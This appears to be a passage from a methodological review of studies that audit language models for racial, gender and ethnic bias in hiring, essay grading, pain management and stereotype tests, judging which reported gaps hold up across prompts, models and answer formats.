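Results from 2024 and earlier conflict and are mostly of historical interest. Keita and colleagues list a 2024 study in which language models favoured White over Hispanic applicants, with acceptance rates that varied across 820 prompt templates. In 2023, Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable race or gender bias. The often-cited 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan found a preference for White names, but it tested three embedding models rather than instruction-following raters.

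### Thirteen models that agree

If the thirteen later models were independent and had no real bias, all their gaps would favor the same group in about one in 4,000 audits. But the models were all given the same instruction, candidates and names. If this instruction shifted every model's gap half a point towards Black names, the models would agree even without real bias, and adding more models would only repeat the shift.

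The thirteen gaps average 0.79 points in favour of Black names. Treating the models as a random sample gives an interval from 0.31 to 1.27, so the finding is robust across the models tested. However, testing more models doesn't reduce the part of the gap-by-prompt variance that all models share. Applying the tipping-point formula to the average gives about 0.3 points. Agreement between models is good evidence that the gap isn't a quirk of one model, but it doesn't show whether the gap is a quirk of the prompt. That evidence is also weaker than thirteen independent models would provide, because several of the models share a developer.

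### What a description of the employer changes

Karvonen and Marks varied the part of the prompt that Gao and colleagues kept short. They asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, and changed the name and pronouns on each résumé. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a two-sentence legal reminder to a long statement of principles. In the realistic version, they added job locations and a description of company culture, copied from Meta's careers page.

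The gaps below are percentage points in favour of Black candidates, for plain yes-or-no answers. Each model's interval comes from its four published gaps and uses the *t* multiplier for four prompts.

| Model | Plain prompt, average | With Meta's description, range | Average | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 to 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 to 4.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 7.2 to 12.6 | 10.3 | 6.6 to 14.0 |
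| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 2.8 to 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 to 5.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 4.1 to 14.9 | 11.6 | 3.5 to 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 7.1 to 11.3 | 8.9 | 5.8 to 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 5.4 to 11.3 | 8.4 | 3.6 to 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 to 9.6 | 6.6 | 0.7 to 12.4 |

Karvonen and Marks's error bars are too narrow to support a general claim. They combine the sampling errors of the four runs but leave out how much the gap differs between instructions. They also treat the runs as independent, although the same résumés appear in all four. The intervals in the table account for the differences between instructions but not for the shared résumés. With just 111 to 120 résumés, the choice of résumés could add a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points if decisions change for the same few résumés under every instruction. The gaps of 8 points or more would still be distinguishable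 from zero, but the three smaller ones would be borderline or indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the increase could come from severity, since the models accepted fewer candidates once the prompt described the company. For Claude Sonnet 4, acceptance fell from about 84 to 68 percent. If the odds ratio behind its 1.1-point gap under the plain prompt had stayed the same, that drop would have widened the gap to about 1.9 points. The observed gap was 8.9 points, so severity alone doesn't explain the increase.

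The four instructions differ too much to count as paraphrases, and none of them worked best for every model. One forbids discrimination in either direction and warns of legal consequences. Mistral's gap was 4.1 points under that instruction, compared with 13 to 15 under the others, but Gemini's was 10.8. GPT-4o had its smallest gap, 1.3 points, under the short legal reminder, while Claude had its largest, 11.3. An auditor who tested one model with one instruction could have reported a gap of 1.3 points or one of about 15, depending on which model and instruction they chose.

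The direction of the gaps was much more stable. Karvonen and Marks also tried a description of General Motors, a demand to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, and having the models reason briefly before answering. They list race gaps based on names for 68 combinations of model, instruction and realistic setting, and 65 of these gaps favour Black candidates. The three exceptions all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. The gaps stayed about the same size when the passages on diversity were removed from Meta's text.

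Karvonen and Marks report that asking for reasoning eliminated the bias under Meta's description until they added the top-10-percent rule. Their figures don't quite support this for GPT-4o, which still favoured Black candidates by 2.7 to 5.4 points under all four instructions. With the rule added, a small gap in points can be a large relative difference. Under one instruction, GPT-4o accepted Black candidates at twice the rate of White candidates, though the gap between 12.6 and 6.3 percent was only 6.3 points.

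An experiment by Karvonen and Marks makes it more likely that the models were reacting to race and not to some accidental feature of the names. They used a separate set of artificial decision questions to find the directions in four open models' activations that distinguish Black from White people and male from female people. They then set each activation to the midpoint along those directions. This changed Mistral's average gap under Meta's description from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 points in favour of White candidates. It also reduced a gap that appeared when résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college.

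The finding holds across the four instructions for at least four of the seven models, but it depends on context and answer format. It covers only one occupation, and four of the seven models come from Google. Every prompt included a warning against bias, so the finding doesn't show what the models do without one.

Gao and colleagues measured a hiring gap of 0.37 points for Gemini-2.5-flash, while Karvonen and Marks measured 8.4 points for a preview version of the same model. The audits used different résumés, instructions and employer descriptions, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference. To estimate how biased Gemini is in hiring generally, one would have to treat all three as sources of random variation, and both studies' intervals would then be far too narrow.

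### Women ahead in selection

In several audits with different designs, models select women more often. In the yes-or-no audit by Gao and colleagues, ten of the twelve models released since 2024 significantly favoured women. The average gap across all twelve is 1.14 points, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.16 when the models are treated as random. Claude 3 Haiku's gap is 5.80 points, and the other eleven average 0.71. Under Meta's description, 25 of the 28 gender gaps in Karvonen and Marks's data favour women, though most are smaller than the race gaps.

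The clearest result comes from *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), in which 22 models chose between two candidates. Each model received a job description and two artificial CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then saw the pair again with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid answers, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. All 22 models favoured women significantly, as did the combined results for every profession except carpenter. The preference was stronger in professions where more women work.

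Rozado's significance test compares the share of women chosen with the share of men chosen as though they came from separate samples. Every choice of a woman is also a rejection of a man, so the test counts each decision twice. Correcting this lowers *z* from 34 to about 24, which makes no practical difference. A more important problem, again, is that the interval omits variation between prompt wordings, because Rozado used several but pooled their results. With a single wording, a standard deviation between wordings of about 3.5 percentage points in the share of women chosen would make the result statistically insignificant. With four equally common wordings, it would have to be about 7 points.

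List position mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured that position. Exchanging the names balanced out the position effect.

The preference almost disappeared when the models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and no single model's difference was significant after correction. Rozado interprets this as a hidden bias that appears when models compare candidates. A simpler explanation is that ratings allow ties. Two similar CVs can both get an 8, but a model that has to pick one must break the tie, and a very slight preference for women's names will then decide many cases. Either way, the finding holds across models and professions but depends on the answer format, so an employer whose software rates applicants one at a time shouldn't expect a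 57 to 43 split.

Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and alternating which label stood for the woman, eliminated the gender gap in the choices. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar result for a Japanese corporate setting, where removing the name nearly eliminated the preference for women. Instructing the models to ignore gender did not reduce the bias in any of the five. These results extend the finding to another country and to one deliberate change of prompt, but not to ordinary rewordings.

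An earlier study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025), had a model score about 361,000 résumés. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, the model scored women higher and Black men lower. Karvonen and Marks describe the biases as mild, at 1 to 2 percent. With so many résumés, the tipping point for any one wording is about half the gap, or 0.5 to 1 percent.

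The higher scores for women agree with the later audits. The penalty for Black men is harder to reconcile with them, because they mostly find that models favour Black candidates. Both findings can be true, since models can favour Black candidates on average while still penalising Black men. An audit that crosses race with gender can check this by reporting results for all four groups. Without that check on current models, the penalty is not established.

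### Men ahead in salary estimates

Keita and colleagues asked models for a salary estimate instead of a decision and found the reverse. They gave five models 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each, prompting each model once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male version received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by $756 to $2,715, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent. In the recruiter role, the gap averages 1.8 percent across the five models, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.5 percent when the models are treated as random effects.

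The gap stayed positive in 48 specifications, each a different way of analysing the same answers. The specifications combine three rules for which answers to keep, four caps on extreme salaries, two choices about trimming and two units of analysis. They show that no single statistical decision produced the result, but they don't test whether the gap would persist if the prompts were worded differently.

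Keita and colleagues also varied the role they gave the models and the information they told them to use. The gap was positive whether the models were told to use only the name, the name and pronouns, or the entire profile. In eight of the ten combinations, it was larger under the name-only instruction than under the entire-profile instruction, although the models received the whole résumé both times. Changing the role under the entire-profile instruction moved the gap by $144 to $704, which was less than the tipping point for each model. The tipping points range from about $380 for GPT-4o-mini to $1,300 for Llama, both in the senior expert role. These results are encouraging, but two roles are too few to estimate a variance, and neither is a paraphrase of the other.

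It is harder to tell what the gap measures, because the male and female versions differed in how they described the candidate as well as in the identity header (name, title and pronouns). For 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues also paired the male header with the "female" description and the female header with the "male" one. This separates the effect of the header from that of the descriptive wording. The effects are percentages of salary, and positive values favour the male header or wording.

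| Model | Header, recruiter | Header, senior expert | Wording, recruiter | Wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | −0.19 | +1.03 | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +0.45 | +1.03 | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +1.99 | +2.34 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +0.47 | +2.48 | +2.85 |

The header raised the estimate significantly in three of the four models for the recruiter, but only in Llama for the senior expert. In those four cases, it accounted for 32 to 59 percent of the total gap. This range overstates the header's average importance because it includes only significant cases and so leaves out GPT-4o-mini, where the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

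Averaging each model's two roles and treating the four models as a random sample gives an effect of 0.8 percent for the header (the man's name and pronouns), with an interval from −0.5 to 2.1 percent. The same calculation gives 1.8 percent for the wording, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.9 percent. The higher salary for the complete male version and the effect of the wording therefore hold up across models and roles, but the effect of a man's name and pronouns alone is not established for language models in general.

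The wording effect may not be bias either. The male versions could include phrases such as "senior manager" or "board committee chair", and a recruiter might reasonably expect someone with those roles to earn more. The wording effect would still matter in practice if men and women describe the same work differently.

Race differences in the same study depended on the model. For the recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant with GPT-3.5 and none with Llama. These results are weak evidence about the effect of race itself, because each version also listed affiliations typical of its group, and four models asked to identify the group recognised the White versions only 8 percent of the time.

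### How both gender gaps can be real

A callback rate and a salary estimate are different quantities, and a model can favour women on one and men on the other. A salary estimate is partly a prediction. American men earn more than comparable women, so a model that has learned this may predict a lower salary for a woman and still be more likely to recommend her for an interview than a comparable man. Nobody has tested that explanation, and Keita and colleagues say only that the two kinds of result need not conflict.

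GPT-4o-mini appears in both audits. It favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callbacks, but in the other audit's recruiter role it gave the complete male version a salary $899 higher. When both versions had the same description, the man's header changed the salary by −$329 (interval −$690 to +$20). This model therefore shows no sign of a pro-male effect of the name, and the apparent conflict between the audits comes from the wording of the descriptions.

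DeepSeek is a better example of a real difference between outputs. It favoured women by 2.12 points in callbacks, but a man's header raised its salary estimate by $1,208 with the description held constant. The two audits may not have used the same version of DeepSeek. If the pattern holds within one version, an employer using it for both tasks would invite slightly more women to interviews and then suggest lower pay for them. Averaging the two gaps into one bias score could cancel them out.

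### Hobbies, languages and Dutch prompts

A résumé without a name can still suggest the applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. The details suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders, with five variations for each of the eight combinations. Eighteen models either compared each résumé with a version without these details or scored it from 1 to 100.

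Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers generally ranked above those with Malay and Indian ones, and Chinese men came first most often. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all models rank the groups identically and 0 when they don't agree at all, was between .42 and .73. This ordering is better evidence than the size of the gaps. Tan and colleagues measure disparity as the best group's result minus the worst group's, which averaged 6 to 7 points. With eight groups, chance alone would make that difference positive, and it would average 5.7 points if each group's result had an independent standard error of 2 points.

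The original scoring prompt included the instruction to "use the full range and be precise", which might have encouraged models to invent differences. Tan and colleagues therefore tested two other versions on four smaller models, one without that instruction and one that replaced it with an instruction to give identical candidates identical scores. A Chinese or Caucasian group came first in all eight runs, and a Malay or Indian group came last in seven. The group scores correlated with the original ones at .84 on average.

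The order of specific groups was less stable than the broad ethnic order. GPT-5-mini placed Caucasian women last under the original prompt, Caucasian men last under the second and Malay men last under the third. The broad ethnic order is robust across the models and fairly stable across these three prompts, but the results don't establish which specific group fares worst. All the models also saw the same five sets of markers per group, so their agreement may depend on those markers, just as agreement under one prompt may depend on its wording.

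Some markers of ethnicity, such as languages, may be relevant to the job. Tan and colleagues changed only the line that lists languages, and the version with Chinese languages did best in all four models. Its lead over the weakest language group ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points. They had excluded postings that required a particular language, but a recruiter could still consider Mandarin useful in a country where about three quarters of residents are Chinese. The experiment therefore shows that the language line affected the results, but not that ethnicity was the reason.

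The gender gap also depended on the format. When models scored résumés separately, those with male markers ranked higher in all four ethnic groups. When models compared résumés directly, those with male markers ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but lower among Malay and Indian ones. Both patterns differ from the preference for women that Rozado found. The difference is less surprising because hobbies and names can produce different biases even when they signal the same group.

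Burema, Schuth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*, tested gender and country of origin using both first names and explicit descriptions. All four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed some bias, and all were sensitive to how the prompts were written. Such sensitivity can mean that wording changes all candidates' chances or that it changes the gap between groups. Their result is a good reason not to trust a Dutch audit that uses only one prompt, but it doesn't establish a direction of bias that would hold across wordings.

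### The null result beside the positive ones

The follow-up audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, which disguised some of its comparisons, found no significant gap between racial groups after correction, but the sizes of its gaps are compatible with Gao and colleagues' results. Its largest demographic gap was about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move about 2 percent of applicants across a pass mark in the middle of the distribution. That is within the range of Gao and colleagues' gaps. The follow-up's hiring ratings also slightly favoured Black names, as theirs did. A gap of 1 point is significant with Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs per model, but usually not with the follow-up's 480 applications and correction for 36 comparisons.

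The gaps of 8 to 12 points in Karvonen and Marks's data are too large for that explanation. They mostly vanished when the prompt did not include a company description, and the follow-up audit did not test the effect of adding one. Its null result is evidence against a large name effect in ordinary ratings and rankings, but it should not reassure an employer that puts its own culture statement into the prompt.

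### Verdicts on the hiring findings

Each verdict applies only to the facet named beside it.

| Finding | Conditions tested | What the interval omits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 favours White names by 2.12 points (Gao and colleagues) | One model, one prompt | Wording, type of cue | Untested across prompts; tipping point 1.07 |
| Later models favour Black names by 0.79 points on average (Gao and colleagues) | Thirteen models, one prompt | Wording, employer description | Robust across models; untested across prompts, with a tipping point of about 0.3 |
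| Models favour Black candidates by 2 to 12 points when the prompt describes the employer (Karvonen and Marks) | Seven models, four instructions, several contexts | Differences between instructions; résumés shared between runs | Robust across instructions in at least four models; dependent on context and answer format |
| Models choose the woman in 56.9 percent of pairs (Rozado) | 22 models, 70 professions, several wordings | Differences between wordings | Robust across models and professions; dependent on answer format |
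| Women score higher and Black men lower (An and colleagues) | About 361,000 résumés | Wording, for any single prompt | Women's advantage agrees with later audits; penalty for Black men not established |
| The complete male version gets a salary 1 to 3 percent higher (Keita and colleagues) | Five models, two roles, three instructions | Paraphrases | Robust across models and roles; untested across paraphrases |
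| A man's name, title and pronouns alone raise the salary (Keita and colleagues) | Four models, two roles, 300 résumés | Paraphrases, differences between models | Not established across models |
| Chinese and Caucasian markers rank above Malay and Indian ones (Tan and colleagues) | 18 models; three scoring prompts on four of them | Other sets of markers, most wordings | Broad order robust across models; exact order not established |
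| Dutch hiring decisions show social bias (Burema and colleagues) | Four models, two types of cue, several prompts | Direction across wordings | Some bias in every model; common direction not established across prompts |
| The racial gap in hiring ratings is smaller than 0.09 points (Vohra and Ravikiran) | Five models, three wordings | Differences between wordings and between profiles | Not established across prompts |

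## Which reported gaps in essay grading, medicine and stereotype tests hold up

Essays are harder to audit for bias than résumés, where an auditor can change the name without changing anything an employer should care about. The clearest signs of a student's background are often in the writing, which the grader is supposed to judge. Some researchers therefore keep an essay's content the same and change a label or the style. Others collect essays from real groups of students and compare a model's scores with human scores.

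### One essay with different labels

In the simplest demonstration, from *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT scored a third-grade essay lower when the prompt called the student Black instead of White. As with résumés, a single comparison is weak evidence of bias. In an older study by Warr, which *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) summarizes, ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing samples differently depending on the student's stated race, class and type of school.

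*genai is racist period* (2024), a blog post, tested five models on two passages, one mentioning classical music and the other rap. All five gave the classical passage a higher average score, by 0.1 to 2.2 points out of 100. Treating the models as a random sample gives an average gap of 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.05 to 2.2. There were 100 calls per model but only two passages, so the interval doesn't account for how the gap might change with different passages or a different prompt.

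Larger recent studies have looked for differences in written feedback instead of gaps in scores. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) randomly assigned descriptions of a student's race, gender, disability or English fluency to 600 eighth-grade essays and gave the essays to four older models, according to Education Week (2026). The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, writes that differences in the feedback are hard to notice in any one response but evident across hundreds of essays. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that implicit and explicit gender cues affected feedback differently, and that the effect of explicit cues varied by model.

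### The same content in another style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 short essays in standard academic English and rewrote each one with slang, non-native phrasing or grammar errors. They told two models to grade only the content, from 1 to 10, and not to penalize style, but the models still penalized it. The tipping points below come from the published effect sizes.

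| Style | Llama 3.3 70B, points lost | Tipping point | Qwen 2.5 72B, points lost | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 1.90 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Non-native | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The penalties for informal and non-native writing would remain even if scores varied a lot between wordings, but it is less clear that they are bias. Jadhav and colleagues had human scores for each question, not for each rewritten version, so no independent reader confirmed that the slang essays argued their case equally well. They also had no placebo, such as a formal rewrite that changed as much text. The same style changes barely lowered scores in programming and lowered them only a little in mathematics. This is mildly reassuring, but the models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks whatever the style.

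In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), a language model turns applicants' essays and letters into templates with male and female versions. The researchers also rebuild the original text from each template to confirm that the process works, a useful check for this kind of audit.

The closest evidence on dialect comes from reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models matched human preferences about 4 percent less accurately on African American Language than on White Mainstream English, and often scored the latter higher. This result supports running a dialect audit of essay grading but can't replace one, because reward models don't apply an essay rubric.

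### Real students and human scores

Researchers at the testing organization ETS had GPT-4o grade more than 13,000 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o penalized Asian American students more than any other group, compared with human raters. FutureEd, an education think tank, cautions that one study doesn't prove a consistent bias and says high achievement may be a factor.

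A model could appear biased against a group even if it ignores who wrote each essay, because models often grade more harshly at some points on the scale than at others. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a test of three leading systems from April 2026 on more than 750 essays, in which the systems often misjudged the best and worst work. A grader that pulls every score towards the middle marks down strong essays and marks up weak ones, so a group with many strong essays appears to be penalised.

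*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) has data that show how far a model can pull scores toward the middle. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, 1,100 by speakers of each of eleven languages. The public data give the human scores only as low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The model placed 42 percent of the low essays in a higher band and 27 percent of the high essays in a lower one.

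If the model made these errors at the same rate for every language group, it would still score the groups differently. Among German speakers' essays, 61 percent were high and almost none were low, so the model would place them 0.13 bands too low on average. Among Arabic speakers' essays, 18 percent were high and 27 percent were low, so it would place them 0.10 bands too high. Comparing the averages would suggest a bias of almost a quarter of a band, even though the model treated equally good essays the same regardless of the writer's language.

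Gayed avoids this by comparing essays within the same band. The order then changes, and German speakers score highest. Speakers of four European languages scored higher than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese in every band, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. The amount of training data from each language doesn't explain the pattern.

But the bands are wide, and one group's essays may be nearer the top of a band. If scores in each region follow a normal distribution that fits the published band shares, the European writers are about half a point better overall. Within bands, their essays are then better by about 0.02 points in the low band, 0.09 in the medium band and 0.13 to 0.21 in the high band. Errors in the human scores add to this difference, because when a stronger and a weaker group receive the same imperfect score, the stronger group's essays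 are probably still a little better. Assuming the human scores have a reliability of .8, this adds about 0.1 points. Together these effects could explain up to half of the gap in the lower two bands and most of it in the top one. Gayed agrees that the data can't separate bias from essay quality.

A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers most in an earlier study that Gayed discusses. That study used essays from the same collection, so the matching result doesn't remove the problem.

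Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, came closest to measuring the effect of prompt wording. GPT-4o scored 5,592 essays by American students under five paraphrased prompts. They averaged the five scores before analysing them, which hides how much the gap changed between prompts. They could still calculate a separate gap for each prompt from the same data.

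They found little gender gap in scoring error overall. GPT-4o didn't correctly identify the author's gender for more than 90 percent of the essays. On those essays, the difference in error between boys and girls was −0.03 points on a six-point scale, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04. On one of the six topics, though, the difference was −0.17.

They also found larger scoring errors for non-native speakers whom GPT-4o recognized as non-native. This doesn't show that recognition caused the errors, because the writers it recognizes are probably those with the weakest English, so the comparison again mixes language background with essay quality. Five of the six topics also had only 26 to 60 essays each by non-native speakers.

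| Study | Models | Prompt wordings | Rubrics | Runs per wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jadhav and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gayed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yang, Raković and colleagues | 1 | 5, averaged | 1 | 1 |

None of the three varied the rubric, so none of their findings have been tested under a different one. This omission is most serious for essay grading, because the rubric determines how much grammar and style should count. A penalty for non-native phrasing is an error if the rubric covers only argument, but partly correct if it rewards fluent English.

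### Pain ratings and opioids

Medical cases allow a cleaner audit because researchers can change a patient's race while keeping the symptoms the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, in 24 configurations, each a model with one reasoning setting. The most informative part gave 17 of the configurations 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. The patient was a man or woman from one of four racial groups, and the prompt either stated the race or implied it with a first name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose.

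None of the audit's 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction across the whole audit. Six were significant when the correction covered only the comparisons within one configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's when the prompt stated race. With race stated, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients', but the median difference was only 0.03 points. When the prompt used names instead, 12 of the 17 rated Black patients' pain higher.

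The audit also supports a claim of near-equality. Every difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point. The opioid results are less precise. The audit showed that 229 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were within ten percentage points of zero, but it could not show this for the other nine.

The analysis averaged three runs for each case and then resampled the cases, so the intervals account for run noise and the choice of cases. They don't account for variation in wording, because the audit used one instruction for these cases. A study with one prompt can rule out a large gap much more safely than it can establish a small one. The largest pain gap, 0.17 points, would stay within a margin of half a point unless the standard deviation between prompts exceeded about 0.19. But the finding that DeepSeek gives Black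 men higher ratings would no longer hold if that standard deviation exceeded 0.06.

A pilot with different cases showed that an audit can find equal pain ratings across races just because the models copy a rating they were given. Those cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61 to 100 percent of responses. The main cases omitted it, but differences between cases still explained 79 to 99 percent of the variance in pain ratings, depending on the configuration, which left little for race to explain.

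The models differed far more in how often they recommended a high dose than in the size of their racial gaps. For White men, one model recommended a high dose in 6 percent of responses and another in 93 percent. Running Gemma 3 12B at higher numerical precision through a different service raised its high-dose rate by about 25 percentage points but barely changed its pain ratings. These shifts mostly cancel when patients are compared with each other, but they affect the dose recommended for every patient.

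The same team earlier reported that swapping a patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of emergency triage decisions in five models. The two results can both be true, because a count of changed decisions doesn't measure the direction of the changes.

### When a prompt mentions gender

Stereotype tests measure which group a model associates with a trait, usually without an applicant or patient to score. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models which pronoun fits a person with a physical attribute, such as long hair. They wrote up to four versions of each prompt, varying whether it mentioned gender and whether it included an explicit instruction. For example, they asked for the first "word" that comes to mind in one version and the first "gendered pronoun" in another.

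They measured the shift between two versions as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}|P_1(g)-P_2(g)|$$

where *g* stands for "he", "she" or "they" and *P* is the share of the probability each pronoun receives. If "he" falls from 60 to 30 percent, "they" rises from 10 to 40 and "she" stays at 30, the shift is 0.3. For most models the average shift was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually mattered more than adding an instruction, although Llama 3.1 8B hardly reacted to it.

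The direction of the change is more informative than its size, because this measure counts any change as positive. When the prompt included gender and an instruction, all the models shifted from "he" towards "they". When Gao and Kreiss reworded two published bias tests to make gender more prominent, the measured bias changed and sometimes reversed.

They suggest that models may have learned to behave differently on prompts that resemble bias tests, but do not claim that the models know they are being tested. A simpler explanation is that asking for a gendered pronoun is a different question from asking for a word, so the two versions measure different things. Testing several rewordings of each version would have shown how much of the shift comes from mentioning gender and how much from ordinary changes in wording. Under either explanation, a gender result from one such test applies only to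 prompts that mention gender in the same way.

### Judging groups together or separately

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converts published bias tests into two formats. In the separate format, a model might be asked in one call whether a school should hire Mary and in another whether it should hire James. In the joint format, the model has to choose one of them. Every prompt leaves out the information needed for a correct answer.

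The gap is the difference between how often a model favours each of the two options. It ranges from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always favouring the same option). The table shows the average size of the gender gap across the paper's ten main models, calculated from the published results.

| Test | Separate, with reasoning | Joint, with reasoning | Separate, no reasoning | Joint, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
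| StereoSet (stereotyped sentences) | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| RedditBias (stereotyped sentences) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| DiscrimEvalGen (who gets a benefit) | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| DecodingTrust (who wrote a toxic sentence) | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

When the models reasoned step by step, judging the groups together widened the gap in all five tests, even when the analysis treated the models as a random sample. Without reasoning, it widened the gap only in BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, so the effect is real but depends heavily on reasoning. The direction of the gap also depends on the test, since the models favoured women for benefits and attributed toxic sentences to men.

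Marcuzzi and colleagues go too far in saying that the separate format gives an illusion of fairness, because separate answers allow ties and a forced choice doesn't, as in Rozado's hiring study. An employer with one vacancy should worry about a slight preference that decides every tie, but an employer that interviews everyone above a pass mark has less reason to worry.

They also conclude that offering a neutral answer makes little difference, because the answers that do pick a group remain skewed. But in DiscrimEvalGen, Llama 3.1 70B's gap was 0.77 when it had to pick a group and less than 0.03 across all answers when it could answer neutrally. It chose the neutral answer 92 percent of the time, and the gap among its remaining answers was 0.33.

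The researchers tested wording with 54 prompts, which combined three versions each of the opening, the instructions and the closing line with two orders of presentation. They ran these on only some of the models and tests. The gaps varied less across the prompts when the models reasoned, particularly in the joint format, so the larger gaps were also more consistent. However, the prompts reuse the same few parts, so they are not 54 independent wordings. If the closing line caused most of the variation, the experiment tested only three versions of the part that mattered.

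### Verdicts outside hiring

Answer format, the type of cue and reasoning are among the facets that matter most, as they are in hiring. Reasoning reduced several gaps in hiring when models judged applicants one at a time, but it enlarged gaps in stereotype tests when models had to choose. Perhaps reasoning helps a model rate equally good people equally, but a forced choice leads it to produce a reason for preferring one. Nobody has tested this directly. In essay grading, the rubric may matter more than any of these facets.

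| Finding | Conditions tested | What the interval omits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal and non-native essays lose 0.9 to 1.9 points out of 10 (Jadhav and colleagues) | Two models, one prompt, one rubric | Wording, rubric, quality of the rewriting | Untested across prompts and rubrics; tipping points 0.45 to 0.96 |
| GPT-4o penalizes Asian American students most (ETS) | One model, real students | Severity that varies along the scale | Untested across models; not established as bias |
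| European writers score 0.2 to 0.3 points above East Asian writers (Gayed) | One model, one prompt, one rubric | Wording, rubric, quality within bands | Untested across prompts and rubrics; not established as bias |
| Scoring errors for boys and girls differ by at most 0.1 points (Yang, Raković and colleagues) | One model, five averaged wordings, one rubric | Differences between wordings | Not established across prompts; untested across rubrics |
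| Pain ratings differ by less than half a point (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*) | 17 configurations, two types of cue, three runs, one prompt | Wording | Robust across models and cues; untested across prompts |
| Opioid offers differ by less than ten percentage points (same audit) | The same | Wording | Not established |
| Models prefer "he" for a person with a given attribute (Gao and Kreiss) | Six models, four tasks, up to four versions of each prompt | Rewordings within each version | Dependent on whether the prompt mentions gender |
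| Joint judging widens gender gaps (Marcuzzi and colleagues) | Ten models, five tests; 54 prompts on some of them | Wording, in the main results | Robust across models with reasoning; dependent on reasoning in three of five tests |

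## When a consistent bias estimate is still wrong

Some of the gaps above are consistent across models, but the models could all be wrong in the same way. Generalizability theory detects only errors that vary between conditions. If every model makes the same error under every prompt, the method counts that error as part of what it is measuring.

### A bonus for longer texts

Kishore simulated an error of this kind by adding a bonus for longer texts to the models' scores but not to the human scores. Averaged over four prompts and three models, the models' scores still correlated with the average human score at .88, well above the usual benchmark of .70, and the two averages were almost equal.

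Kishore found the error with a separate test, subtracting each text's average human score from its average model score and regressing the difference on the text's length. The difference grew by 0.23 points (95 percent interval 0.15 to 0.32) for every standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words. If two texts were equally good but one was 19 words longer, the longer one's average model score would be nearly half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 5.

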